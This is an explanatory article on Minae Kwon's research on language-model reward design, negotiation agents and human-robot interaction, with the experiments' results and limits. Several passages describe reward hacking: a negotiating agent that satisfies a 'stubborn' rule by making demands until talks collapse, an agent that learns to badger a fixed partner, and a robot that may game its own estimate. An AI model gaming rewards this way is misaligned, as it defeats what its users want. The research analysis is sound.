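# Minae Kwon's research on using language models to specify rewards

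## The problem of specifying rewards, and who Minae Kwon is

Minae Kwon is a computer scientist who studies how people can tell AI systems what they want. She received her PhD from Stanford University in 2023 under Dorsa Sadigh, who designs algorithms for robots and other agents that interact with people. Her best-known idea comes from *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which proposed that a user could describe a wanted behaviour in words, or with a handful of examples, and have a large language model, a program trained on internet-scale text, score an agent's behaviour during training. The model takes an account of what the agent has just done and outputs yes or no, depending on whether it fits the user's description. The agent learns from this output as its reward.

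### How a reward misses its purpose

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state and moves to a new state with some probability. People specify the agent's goal only through the reward function R(s, a), which assigns a number to taking action a in state s. Over an episode, one complete run of the task, the rewards add up to r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The training algorithm adjusts the agent to maximize this sum on average.

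One task that Kwon and colleagues used is small enough to show what can go wrong. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have to divide a book, a hat and three balls. In one round, the hat is worth 7 points to Alice, each ball 1 and the book nothing. The hat is worth 7 points to Bob, the book 3 and the balls nothing. Neither agent sees the other's values, and both get zero if they fail to agree. The obvious reward for Alice is the number of points Alice ends up with. If Alice gets the hat and all the balls, that reward is 10, and Bob is left with the book, worth 3 points.

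Suppose the user wants a stubborn negotiator, and a programmer writes a rule that gives a reward of 1 if Alice keeps repeating the same proposal and 0 otherwise. An agent can earn the full reward by repeatedly demanding every item until the talks collapse and the user gets nothing. An unacceptable demand is even the safest choice, because if Bob accepts an offer at once, Alice has no chance to repeat it. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward as given while failing at what it was meant to measure. Kwon and colleagues point to cases in autonomous driving and in game-playing programs.

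They did define stubbornness by almost exactly this rule, but only to check trained agents in an experiment where repetition was set as the whole objective. The rule is harmless there. It would produce the wrong behavior for someone who wants a firm bargainer and also a deal, yet the formula is the same in both situations.

The same experiments produced a less clear-cut case. For a "competitive" style, the exact objective was that Alice should finish with more points than Bob. Agents trained directly on that objective failed to reach a deal more often than agents trained on the language model's verdicts. Kwon and colleagues present this result as an example of what reward hacking or chance in training can do. "Reward hacking" fits loosely at best, since a failed negotiation leaves both sides with zero points and so earns nothing under the competitive objective either. The reward was correct,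 but training did not get the agents to satisfy it reliably, which is a different problem from a badly specified reward.

Objectives can also fail when every agent has a sensible reward and pursues it perfectly. Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, give the example of self-driving cars that each minimise their occupant's commute. Four cars travel from S to E, either through A or through B. Each route has one road that takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars on it, and another that always takes 45 minutes. The cars split two and two, so everybody needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then a new road that takes no time opens between A and B, and a car can now use both of the roads that slow with traffic. Even with all four cars on it, each of those roads takes 40 minutes, which is still less than 45. Every car therefore switches,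 and everybody now needs 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. This is Braess's paradox, and Kwon and colleagues state that it does not come from reward hacking. Kwon's best-known work concentrates on another part of the problem of objectives, which is getting one person's wishes into one agent's reward.

### Writing a reward or learning one

Reward specification, or reward design, is the task of writing or learning a reward that captures what a person wants. Kwon and colleagues introduce it with an example of two people who each want an agent to negotiate a salary. A working mother fighting for a livable wage may want her agent to be stubborn, while a new hire who hopes for a good relationship with the company may want a more versatile one. Each needs a way to convey this preference to the agent.

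The first way is to write the reward by hand. This needs no data, but someone has to turn a wish into a formula, which is hard for a wish like "versatile". For their tests, Kwon and colleagues defined a versatile negotiator as one that never makes the same proposal twice. An agent that made a random new offer at every turn would meet that definition but be of little use to the new hire. The new hire's wish also has at least two parts, money and goodwill, and somebody has to decide how much money a given amount of goodwill is worth. If they get this wrong, an agent that optimises hard will exploit the error.

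Rewards are harder to specify outside the negotiation game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) raises the question of what a suitable reward would be for a household robot or a car in a busy city. It adds that rewards that seem well defined at first can produce unexpected behaviour because conditions change after training or the agent optimises the reward too far.

The second way is to learn the reward from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person demonstrates the task and an algorithm infers a reward that would explain the demonstration. The user doesn't have to write a formula, but somebody has to be able to do the task well. For example, someone who wants an agent to negotiate for her because she negotiates badly can't provide expert demonstrations.

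Preferences are easier for people to provide, because they only have to say which of two behaviours they like better. This is the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with ChatGPT. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes its usual three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they use RL to train the language model to score well with the reward model. Lambert explains that preference data serves as "the proxy signal" because nobody can write down a precise function for what people want from a model's output.

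Kwon and colleagues note that preference methods tend either to need large datasets or to restrict the form of the reward, for example by making it linear. A linear reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed or distance from an obstacle. For this assumption they cite a 2017 paper by Sadigh, Kwon's supervisor. If only the weights are unknown, a modest number of comparisons can determine them. But someone still has to choose the features by hand, which brings back part of the first problem. A simpler approach is to label whole episodes as good or bad and train a classifier on the labels, but this fails when the user provides only one or two.

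Their last complaint is that a reward made for one user doesn't carry over to the next, whether it was written by hand or learned. The mother's labels are of no use to the new hire, and her reward function is close to the opposite of what the new hire needs. How much this matters depends on how many people can share a reward. A company that trains one general assistant can use the same preference data for all its users, so the complaint is fairly weak there. It is much stronger for agents that act for one person with particular aims, which is the case Kwon and colleagues chose. They hoped that a language model had already learned from its training text what people tend to mean by words such as "stubborn", so that each new user would have to supply only a description or a few examples.

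### From robots to language agents

Kwon came to this question from human-robot interaction. Her earliest entry in the computer science bibliography dblp is a 2016 paper with Malte Jung and Ross Knepper on what people expect of social robots. While at Cornell University, she worked with Huang and Dragan on *Expressing Robot Incapability* (2018), which develops motions that show what a robot is trying to do and why it cannot do it. For example, a robot whose hand cannot lift a heavy cup raises its elbow instead. Finding such motions required choosing a cost function, which is a reward with the sign reversed. One natural candidate failed because it made the robot copy the change in its joints that a successful lift would have involved, which lowered the elbow.

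Kwon was a PhD student in ILIAD, Sadigh's group at Stanford, from 2018 to 2023. Her papers from those years moved from robots that work alongside people to negotiating agents in 2021, and then to language models from 2022 onwards. According to her homepage, she spent the summer of 2021 at Facebook AI Research, where she worked on language agents for CICERO, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy and negotiates with the other players in ordinary language. She spent the autumn of 2022 at DeepMind with its Game Theory and Multiagent Team. The paper with the traffic example, a finalist for best paper at its workshop, lists her under both Stanford and DeepMind.

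In August 2023 she reported that she had been selected for EECS Rising Stars, an annual workshop for graduate students and postdocs of historically marginalised or underrepresented genders who are considering academic careers in electrical engineering and computer science. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Postdoc Ning Luo Selected for EECS Rising Stars Workshop*, the 2023 workshop invited 101 of 290 applicants. Kwon's homepage still describes her as a PhD student, but the alumni list on Stanford ILIAD's *People* page lists her next position as Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models.

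Kwon states her aims most directly on her homepage, where she writes that she is interested in "making AI systems easy to use for all humans". She splits this into two questions: whether people can communicate their objectives intuitively, and whether researchers can train agents aligned with those objectives. She adds that her research heavily emphasizes human studies and learning from human data. Her published views concern communicating objectives to machines.

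### *Scaling human feedback*

Her dissertation, *Scaling human feedback* (Kwon, 2023), which Stanford ILIAD's *Publications* page dates to December 2023, makes an economic argument about the same matter. Kwon notes that data produced by people has been pivotal to progress in AI, and that developers will need more of it, and more specialised kinds, as models grow and take on a wider range of tasks. She concludes that the existing ways of getting this data are becoming unsustainable, because they are expensive and require a lot of effort or knowledge of the field from users. She proposes that a person give a small input, in words or as a small dataset, and that a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data that can serve many tasks) expand it into detailed feedback.

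The thesis has three parts, and each reduces the human's work in a different way. The first uses a language model to provide the reward, so the user can state an objective without a complicated formula or a large dataset. The second deals with objectives that start out poorly defined or biased. Here the system still has to ask people for more information, and Kwon offers an algorithm that chooses its questions so that it needs fewer of them. The third gathers missing information without human involvement.

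These savings differ in where the information comes from. Asking fewer and better questions still leaves the answers to people. When a model expands a short description, it fills in whatever the user left out, using what it has learned about people in general. That will often be right, but it is most likely to go wrong when a user's wishes are unusual, which is also when a reward tailored to that user would be worth having. Gathering information without people should work well for facts about the world, such as what is in a room, but it cannot determine which of two outcomes a particular person would prefer if that person has given no sign of it.

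The list of burdens that opens the thesis is also in some tension with Kwon's own method, which relies on a prompt. Alongside demonstrations, preferences and objective functions, the list includes designing prompts, the written instructions that people give to a language model. When Kwon and colleagues introduced the method, they had listed as a potential disadvantage that it was unclear how much prompt design a language model would need before it could reliably infer what a user intends.

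## "Reward Design with Language Models": the method and its results

A reward function takes a state and an action and returns a number, whereas a language model takes and returns text. To use a language model as a reward function, Kwon and colleagues had to add one step that converts states and actions into text and another that converts the model's output into a number. Much of the practical work in their method lies in these two steps.

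### The training loop

The user states the objective once, before training begins. This can be a few examples of good and bad behaviour (few-shot prompting) or a description with no examples at all (zero-shot prompting). The statement becomes one of four parts of the prompt:

- ρ₁ describes the task.
- ρ₂ gives the user's objective.
- ρ₃ describes what the agent did in the latest episode.
- ρ₄ asks whether that behaviour satisfies the objective.

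A small program f, which Kwon and colleagues call a parser, writes ρ₃ by turning states and actions into text. It may cover the whole episode or only its final state. A second parser, g, searches the language model's output for "Yes" or "No" and returns 1 or 0. With the four parts joined end to end into a single prompt ρ, the reward for an episode is

r = g(LLM(ρ)).

Any RL algorithm can use this number to update the agent's weights. The agent then plays another episode, f turns that episode into text, and the cycle repeats. In the rare cases where the language model's output contains neither word, training skips the episode.

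The paper's illustration uses the game in which Alice and Bob divide books, hats and balls. A user who wants Alice to be "versatile" supplies one example negotiation. Alice asks for the book and the hat, Bob asks for the hat, and Alice then asks for the book and a ball. They agree, and Alice gets 4 points. The user labels this "yes" and gives the reason that Alice suggested different proposals. Later, during training, Alice asks for the book and the hat, Bob again asks for the hat, and Alice repeats her first offer. They agree, and each gets 5 points. The language model outputs "no" when prompted on whether Alice is a versatile negotiator, and g turns that into a reward of 0. Alice earned more points than in the user's example, but points don't affect the reward.

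Kwon and colleagues wrote both parsers by hand for each task. The user doesn't have to write a reward function, but an engineer still has to decide what f outputs. If f gave only the final split, no language model could distinguish a versatile Alice from a stubborn one. The method also can't handle anything that f can't express as text. For such cases, Kwon and colleagues suggest models that take images as well as text. They name the yes-or-no reward as another limitation, since an Alice who repeats one offer out of ten gets the same 0 as an Alice who repeats all ten. They planned to explore using the language model's word probabilities as a graded reward, but did not try it in this paper.

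### What the experiments measured

Kwon and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, and repeated the training with three random seeds. They set the model's temperature to 0, which removes deliberate randomness from its answers. They also defined each objective exactly and used that definition as the true reward, both to check results and to train a comparison agent.

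"Reward Design with Language Models" reports two measures. Labelling accuracy is how often the language model's labels match the true reward during training. Agent accuracy is how often the trained agent's behaviour satisfies the true reward. The averages for each task are below. The baseline is a small supervised classifier in the Ultimatum Game and DealOrNoDeal, and a prompt that states no objective in the matrix games.

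| Task | Labelling accuracy, baseline | Labelling accuracy, language model | Agent accuracy, baseline | Agent accuracy, language model | Agent accuracy, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Matrix games | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DealOrNoDeal | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 35%, matches the mean gap in agent accuracy across the three tasks, in percentage points.

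### The Ultimatum Game

In the Ultimatum Game, a Proposer offers to split a sum of money and a Responder accepts or rejects. If the Responder rejects, both get nothing. A Responder who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people often reject offers they find unfair. Kwon and colleagues had the agent play the Responder and gave it five users to satisfy. One user rejects anything below 30% of the money, and another rejects anything below 60%. Two others reject unfair offers, one if they are below $10 and the other if they are below $100. The fifth rejects everything except an exact half.

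The language model got either ten labelled examples without explanations or one example with a short explanation. With ten examples, it and the classifier did about equally well, which is unsurprising because each objective reduces to a simple cut-off. With one example, the language model's accuracy stayed high while the classifier's fell. The language model's accuracy depended on the explanation. When Kwon and colleagues removed it, labelling accuracy dropped by about 32 points and agent accuracy by about 29.

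In the published prompt, the Proposer offers $0.22 out of $10, the Responder rejects it, and the label is "desirable". The explanation is that $0.22 is less than $3, so the Responder should reject. Three dollars is 30% of $10, exactly the cut-off the language model was supposed to work out. Kwon and colleagues say that they do not explicitly mention the true objective in the prompt. The prompt does omit the percentage, but the $3 figure reveals it. Without the explanation, the example fits every cut-off above 2.2%, so no learner could tell from it that this user wanted 30%.

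The classifier took only numbers as input, so in the single-example comparison, only the language model received the explanation, which stated the rule. The result shows that a language model can use a sentence of reasoning in place of many labels. This helps users who can write such a sentence, although a user who can write "less than $3" is already close to writing the reward function.

The comparison favoured the classifier in one respect. Kwon and colleagues kept the version of it that scored best on the 50 test proposals, which would normally inflate its results.

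They also reduced the number of queries to GPT-3 by collecting its labels for those 50 proposals in a batch and saving them. The agent then trained on the saved labels, and its accuracy closely followed theirs. This shortcut is reasonable in a game with one move and two possible actions, but it meant that the agent could not discover new behaviour that the language model would mislabel.

The task description ρ₁ mattered little. Removing it raised labelling accuracy by about 8 points in the single-example prompt and lowered accuracy by about 4 points in the ten-example prompt.

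### Matrix games

The second task tested zero-shot prompting. A matrix game lists what two players get for each combination of their actions, and Kwon and colleagues used four famous ones: Battle of the Sexes, Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each has four possible outcomes. The objectives were four standard ideas from economics and philosophy:

- **Total welfare:** the sum of the two players' rewards is as large as possible.
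- **Equality:** both players get the same reward.
- **Rawlsian fairness:** the worse-off player gets as much as possible.
- **Pareto-optimality:** neither player could get more without the other getting less.

In the paper's version of Chicken, the four outcomes give the two players rewards of (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (0, 0). The first three each total 4, so they all maximise total welfare, and all are Pareto-optimal. Only (2, 2) satisfies Rawlsian fairness. Both (2, 2) and (0, 0) satisfy equality. An agent trained on accurate equality labels could therefore be fully rewarded for reaching (0, 0), which would please few people who asked for equality, so the objective is incomplete even when the labels are correct.

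The prompt listed the outcomes as a multiple-choice question without naming the game, asked the language model to think step by step, and had it complete a definition of the objective before choosing. The baseline prompt asked only which outcomes the players should select. Stating the objective raised labelling accuracy from 0.19 to 0.61. The baseline was close to random guessing, and its output often contained invented payoffs, so the comparison shows that the language model used the stated objective. This result can't tell us whether prompting is better than writing the reward by hand. A programmer can express total welfare in one line of code, and the other three objectives are not much harder.

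Kwon and colleagues scored the labels leniently, counting an answer as correct if it contained no wrong outcome, even if it missed some right ones. They point out that an agent needs only one correct outcome to learn from, which helps explain why agent accuracy reached 0.88 while labelling accuracy was 0.61. Agent accuracy was perfect on total welfare and equality and 0.75 on the other two. The agent's task was also very easy, because it chose directly among the four joint outcomes for both players and faced no opponent.

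The language model made most of its mistakes after the definition, because it was inconsistent at working out which outcomes fit. It completed three of the four definitions correctly, and Kwon and colleagues marked the fourth, Rawlsian fairness, as partly correct. They also scrambled the games by randomly reassigning the payoffs among the pairs of actions, to guard against any bias from the order in which the prompt listed the outcomes. Accuracy fell for most objectives, and the average gain over the baseline shrank from 48 points to 36. Kwon and colleagues suggested that this was because the standard versions of the games had probably appeared in GPT-3's training text.

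Later evidence fits this suspicion. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had perfect accuracy on textbook games but succeeded on only 34% of anonymous, randomly generated games with two actions per player. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered this to 10%. Their task was harder than Kwon's, since the model had to find equilibrium strategies for players with opposed interests rather than only identify which payoffs met a definition. The result is also weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Still, it is a good reason not to judge a reward model on games it may have memorised.

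Two procedural details limit how far the matrix-game results apply to the full training loop. Kwon and colleagues again queried GPT-3 in batches and saved the labels. Because its zero-shot answers varied so much in form, the researchers read them by hand, doing the job of the parser g. That is manageable for a few games with four outcomes each, but not for a training run with thousands of episodes. They had also tuned the prompt's wording on Battle of the Sexes, one of the four games in the test.

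### Negotiating in a chosen style

DealOrNoDeal is the most demanding of the three tasks and the only one in which the language model judged episodes during training. It is the game with books, hats and balls, and Kwon had used its environment in earlier research on negotiation. A negotiation can last up to 100 steps. The agents choose among five moves (propose, insist, agree, disagree and end) rather than writing sentences, and each propose or insist move includes a division of the items. Alice first learned to imitate human negotiations and then trained with RL against Bob, whose policy stayed fixed.

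Kwon and colleagues defined four styles and measured how the agents trained on the language model's verdicts behaved in each. "Advantage" is Alice's points minus Bob's, and "unique moves" is the share of Alice's moves in a negotiation that do not repeat an earlier one.

| Style | Exact definition | Advantage | Unique moves | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | Alice does not make the same proposal more than once | 0.17 | 99% | 98% |
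| Push-over | Alice gets fewer points than Bob | −2.95 | 82% | 100% |
| Competitive | Alice gets more points than Bob | 2.92 | 74% | 88% |
| Stubborn | Alice repeatedly makes the same proposal | 1.36 | 52% | 82% |

The styles differed clearly, and each has a drawback. The push-over always gets a deal, but on poor terms. The competitive agent finishes almost three points ahead of Bob on average but fails to reach a deal in about one negotiation in eight. The stubborn agent fails more often, and its average lead is less than half as large, with results that vary a lot. In one published example, with the same items and values as in the previous section, the stubborn Alice demands the hat and one ball five times in a row while Bob keeps asking for the hat. Alice finally gives up her demand for the ball, but Bob still refuses, and both get nothing.

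The prompt for each style contained three negotiations, each with a yes-or-no label and a short explanation. The language model reached a labelling accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for the classifier. Agents trained on its labels scored 0.80, compared with 0.33 for those trained on the classifier's. Agents trained on the true reward scored 0.84, so the language model's errors lowered its agents' scores only slightly on average.

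The versatile style is the exception on labelling. The classifier labelled it about as accurately as the language model did, because it predicted "no" 96% of the time and about 70% of the episodes were not versatile. But the classifier's agents failed to learn the style. A classifier that always predicted "no" would have been right about 70% of the time while never giving Alice a reward to learn from, so the two measures need to be read together.

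Kwon and colleagues trained the baseline classifier, a neural network, on the same three negotiations that they put in the prompt. It fitted all three perfectly but generalised poorly, as one would expect from so little data. In a more informative follow-up test, they kept adding labelled negotiations to the training set and found that the classifier needed hundreds more to match the language model. They did not compare their method with preference learning, one of the approaches they hoped to improve on.

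The explanations again contained much of the answer. Kwon and colleagues write that they gave the language model only examples of each style, not definitions. But in the published prompt for "stubborn", the explanation for the positive example says that Alice "repeatedly suggested the same proposal", which is the definition almost word for word. The two negative examples say that Alice did not do this. So at least for this style, the experiment mainly tested whether GPT-3 could apply a stated rule to a transcript. That ability is useful, and the classifier lacked it, but the result is weaker evidence that a language model already knows what people mean by "stubborn".

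### The pilot with ten users

The pilot study is closer to the method's intended use, because nobody had written a true reward. Ten people each chose a style for their agent. They could pick one of the four existing styles, without knowing how the researchers had defined it, or name their own. Four chose gentle styles such as "polite" or "compromising", two chose "versatile", and four chose tougher styles such as "stubborn" or "ambitious".

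Each person then looked at ten negotiations by an agent with no particular style and selected three, including at least one that showed the chosen style and one that didn't. They labelled these and wrote the explanations themselves. Kwon and colleagues put the examples in the prompt and trained an agent, then trained a second agent on the same examples with the yes and no labels swapped. Finally, each person rated how well both agents matched the chosen style in ten new negotiations, on a scale from 1 to 5. The first agent averaged 3.72 and the second 1.56, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001).

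This is the best evidence in the paper that ordinary users' own words and examples can steer an agent. The comparison is a weak test, though, because an agent trained to do the opposite of what someone wants ought to score badly. The gap mostly shows that the labels had an effect in the right direction. A comparison with the original agent with no style, or with one trained by a rival method, would have been more informative. The rating of 3.72 is above the middle of the scale but leaves room for improvement, and ten people are too few to show which kinds of style work well. Kwon and colleagues called the study a pilot and said they planned a larger one.

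The procedure also depends on the user finding a suitable example among the ten offered. A user who wants a style that the untrained agent never shows would have nothing to select.

### Changing the prompt and the model

Since the method replaces reward design with prompt design, Kwon and colleagues checked how much the prompt's wording matters for one style, "stubborn". Labelling accuracy for that style was 0.97 with the original prompt and 0.58 with the classifier.

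Replacing "stubborn" with "headstrong", "obstinate" or the rare "froward" gave an average of 0.91. Using different example negotiations gave 0.93, even though some sets of examples had only positive or only negative labels. Changing the explanations had the largest effect, lowering the average to 0.79. This test included two alternative sets of explanations that a user might plausibly have written, and a prompt with no explanations.

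Kwon and colleagues conclude that the language model can be quite robust to different prompts, since every variation still beat the classifier. The drop to 0.79 may matter more to users, because it suggests that the method works best for people who can say precisely why an example is good or bad. Many people who struggle to define what they want will struggle with that too. The claim of robustness also rests on only one style, which has a clear definition. A word like "considerate" leaves much more room for explanations to differ.

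They also tried GPT-2, a much smaller language model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Its labelling accuracy was 15 points lower than GPT-3's but still 24 points higher than the classifier's. Agent accuracy fell much further, by 49 points, to slightly below that of agents trained with the classifier's labels.

Kwon and colleagues discuss the gap as a matter of size and expected models larger than GPT-2 to close it. But text-davinci-002 differed from GPT-2 in more than size. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), it was built on a model trained on billions of lines of code as well as ordinary text. OpenAI then fine-tuned it on demonstrations written by people and on outputs that human raters had given the top score. Training to follow instructions could easily help with a yes-or-no prompt, and the experiment can't separate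 that effect from the effect of size.

Nobody can now repeat the experiments exactly, because OpenAI shut down text-davinci-002 on 4 January 2024, according to its *Deprecations* page. The published scores measure what a language model from 2022 could do, but other researchers can run the same tests with a newer model because Kwon and colleagues released their prompts and training code for all three tasks.

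## Her studies of robots, negotiation and missing information

In the reward experiments, the agents knew which items were on the table, and Bob's policy never changed. Robots that work among people seldom face such predictable conditions. A robot with a well-stated goal can still fail because it misjudges what someone is about to do or misses a detail of the scene. Kwon worked on both problems before and after the reward paper. The earliest of these studies deals with the reverse problem, where people don't understand what the robot is doing.

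### Showing and reading intentions

When a robot's gripper stops on a cup, the cup may be too heavy or the robot's software may have crashed. In *Expressing Robot Incapability* (2018), Kwon and colleagues have the robot make an extra motion, called an attempt, from the point where the task failed. An optimiser looks for a smooth motion that keeps the gripper where it is stuck while the elbow, shoulder and base imitate the motion the gripper would have made. If the cup is too heavy, the gripper would have moved up, so the robot raises its elbow. If a shelf won't budge, the gripper would have moved forwards, so the robot's body moves towards the shelf.

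The cost for each body part is −‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖ (cos φ)ᵏ, where v₁ is the part's own movement, v₂ is the missing movement of the gripper and φ is the angle between them. Minimising this cost favours large movements in the right direction, and a higher k gives direction more weight. A plain squared distance worked less well because it produced a "push" in which the robot barely moved.

The main study showed 120 people videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks. Half saw the optimised attempts, and half saw the existing approach, in which the robot repeats the failing action. Of those who saw the optimised attempts, 95% ranked the correct goal first, compared with 60% of those who saw repetition. The benefit was largest for pushing, since a hand on a cup already suggests lifting. The method only covers tasks in which the gripper can't move any further, so it doesn't apply when a robot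 fails because it can't see the cup.

In *Influencing Leading and Following in Human-Robot Teams*, Kwon, Li and colleagues (2019) studied the opposite task of reading people, in whole groups. Their motivating case is a rescue drone that learns where the survivors are but can't talk to the volunteers on the ground. According to a Stanford AI Lab blog post on the work, modelling each volunteer separately takes too much computation as the group grows. The researchers modelled the relations between people instead.

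They turned the rescue into a game in which players move around a plane and must converge on one of several goals without speaking. Each player follows either a goal or another player. A neural network uses the players' movements to estimate, for each possible pair, the probability that one is following the other. The program then keeps each player's most probable leader, skipping any choice that would make players follow each other in a circle. In the resulting leader-follower graph, the player with the most followers is usually the best one to influence. To choose a move, the robot projects everybody's positions a few steps ahead, recalculates the graph for each possible move, and picks the move that brings the graph closest to the desired one.

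In a longer journal article with the same title, Li, Kwon and Sadigh report that a network trained on simulated three-player games identified the right leader 63% of the time in games between three real people. Random guessing would be right 29% of the time. The evidence on steering is more mixed. When the robot tried to make a simulated player follow it, the probability of being followed averaged 73%, compared with 26% for a robot moving at random. But that probability is the network's own estimate, and the robot chose its moves to raise it, so the result could reflect reward hacking.

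The other two tasks had independent measures. In one, a robot used the graph to delay three simulated people in agreeing on one of two goals. It kept the game going for 305 steps on average, compared with 231 for the best strategy without the graph. The graph hardly helped when the robot had to lead the team to the best goal. With three possible goals, going to the best one and waiting succeeded in 42 of 100 games, compared with 38 for the better graph-based strategy. With six goals, the figures were 21 and 22, a difference that could easily be chance.

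The steering tests used simulated people who were drawn partly to a goal and partly to the centre of the crowd. Real groups are less orderly. When Li and colleagues had five people play a related chasing game, some players formed alliances, which a model built from separate pairs can't represent well. Groups are still difficult for much newer systems. *LeadVLA* (2026), which trains a robot to lead a person along a route, reports that the robot performs substantially worse than humans when it has to handle several people, interference on the route and ambiguous references at once.

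### People who prefer a sure thing

Predicting even one person requires some theory of how people choose. The usual theory in robotics is that they are "noisily rational", meaning that they mostly pick the option with the highest expected reward but sometimes slip. Written out, the probability of choosing action a is

P(a) = exp(θR(a)) / Σ exp(θR(a′)),

where R(a) is the expected reward, the sum runs over all available actions, and θ measures how reliably the person picks the best one. At θ = 0 the choice is random.

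Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, show where this formula fails. Offered either $100 for certain or an 80% chance of $130, people tend to take the $100, even though the gamble is worth 0.8 × 130 = $104 on average. No value of θ can reproduce this preference, because the formula always gives the option with the higher expected reward a probability of at least one half.

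Their alternative is cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics that changes both the money and the odds to reflect how people perceive them. For gains, it replaces a reward R with Rᵅ and a probability p with

w(p) = pᵞ / (pᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ)^(1/γ).

With α = 0.88 and γ = 0.61, for example, the $130 counts as 72.5, the $100 counts as 57.5, and the 80% chance feels like about 61%. The gamble is then worth roughly 0.61 × 72.5 = 44, well below 57.5. Applied to these values with θ = 0.1, the same choice formula predicts that about 79% of people take the sure $100, whereas the noisily rational model with the same θ predicts 40%. The theory has a separate curve for losses and a multiplier λ, which makes a loss weigh more than an equal gain when λ is above 1.

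In an online study, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light on the way to return a rental car. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, and stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. When the light turned red only 5% of the time, accelerating was the rational choice, but most people still stopped. The risk-aware model fitted these choices much better. When the light turned red 95% of the time, stopping was also the rational choice, and the two models did equally well.

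Kwon and colleagues then used a robot arm that built towers of cups with a partner. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. In the laboratory study, ten people built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The robot that assumed people made near-rational choices kept reaching for cups that its partner wanted. With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. Both differences were statistically significant.

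The laboratory result is more convincing than the online ones, because in the online studies the researchers tested each model on the same choices they had fitted it to. The risk-aware model has six adjustable parameters and its rival has one, so a closer fit is unsurprising when there are only two options to predict. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the extra parameters could cause overfitting when data are scarce.

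A more serious limitation is that the robot must already know the rewards and probabilities that the person faces. "Suboptimal" means earning fewer of the points that the researchers assigned. If a driver stops at a yellow light because they care about safety, which the fines left out, they are choosing well and the researchers' reward is incomplete.

### Asking an expert about unfamiliar moves

A negotiating agent depends on a model of other people in another way, because it learns by practising against one. Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) used the DealOrNoDeal game in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, two years before the reward paper. They wanted their agent, Alice, to both win points and reach Pareto-optimal deals, but the standard training methods achieved only one or the other.

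An agent that only imitates recorded human negotiations picks up the habits in the recordings. Crowdworkers who want to save time may settle for short, easy negotiations, and an agent that copies them becomes passive. With reinforcement learning (RL), the learning agent, Alice, can try new tactics against a partner agent, Bob, and keep those that earn points. But Bob learned from the same recordings and stays fixed, so it has no good response when Alice keeps repeating an unfair demand, a behaviour it never encountered in training. Alice isn't penalized for this and learns to keep doing it. Alternating between RL and imitation keeps Alice from drifting so far, but it also reinforces the original habits.

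The solution was to let Bob learn too, with help from an expert at selected moments. Bob's model assigns a probability to every move Alice makes, given the conversation so far. The novelty score of a negotiation is the logarithm of the lowest of these probabilities:

s = min log p(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁, c),

where xₜ is Alice's move at step t and c contains the item counts and Alice's values. If Alice's three moves had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.01, the score would be log 0.01, or about −4.6. One very surprising move is therefore enough to flag a negotiation, however ordinary the rest of it was.

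The program ranks the negotiations and sends the most novel ones to the expert, who takes over Bob's side and finishes them. Bob then retrains on the enlarged dataset, and Alice goes back to practising against the improved Bob. If the expert responds to badgering by disagreeing or walking away, Bob learns to do the same, and badgering no longer helps Alice.

Kwon and colleagues started every method from a deliberately poor dataset, made from negotiations in which fewer than half of the moves were distinct. The expert was another program, trained on the full dataset. Over 20 random seeds, plain RL won the most points relative to its partner but had the fewest agreements and the lowest share of Pareto-optimal deals. Imitation, with or without RL, won fewer points relative to its partner but had more agreements and a higher share of Pareto-optimal deals. Targeted acquisition came in between,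 with a high points advantage and better deals than plain RL.

Targeted acquisition found a more balanced compromise than the alternatives, but it did not beat them on every measure. The two sides reached the highest possible combined score in 4% of negotiations with targeted acquisition, 3% with plain RL and 7% with imitation.

The researchers also had 101 people negotiate with the agents and found the same pattern. On average, every agent, including the expert, finished with fewer points than its human partners, which suggests that people bargain harder than the recordings had implied. Participants rated the targeted agent and the mixed RL-and-imitation agent among the fairest and most effective, and were willing to have either represent them, although plain RL won more points than the mixed agent. A reward that counts only points would therefore leave out part of what these people wanted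 from a negotiator.

Kwon and colleagues tried to add the missing part to the reward by giving Alice a bonus of 1 for any Pareto-optimal deal, on top of up to 10 points for the items. They also tested a version that scaled the item points down to between 0 and 1. Agreement rose, but the share of Pareto-optimal deals fell. They suspected that Alice received the all-or-nothing bonus too rarely to learn from it. They added that more careful tuning might work, so the failure of this obvious formula doesn't rule out others.

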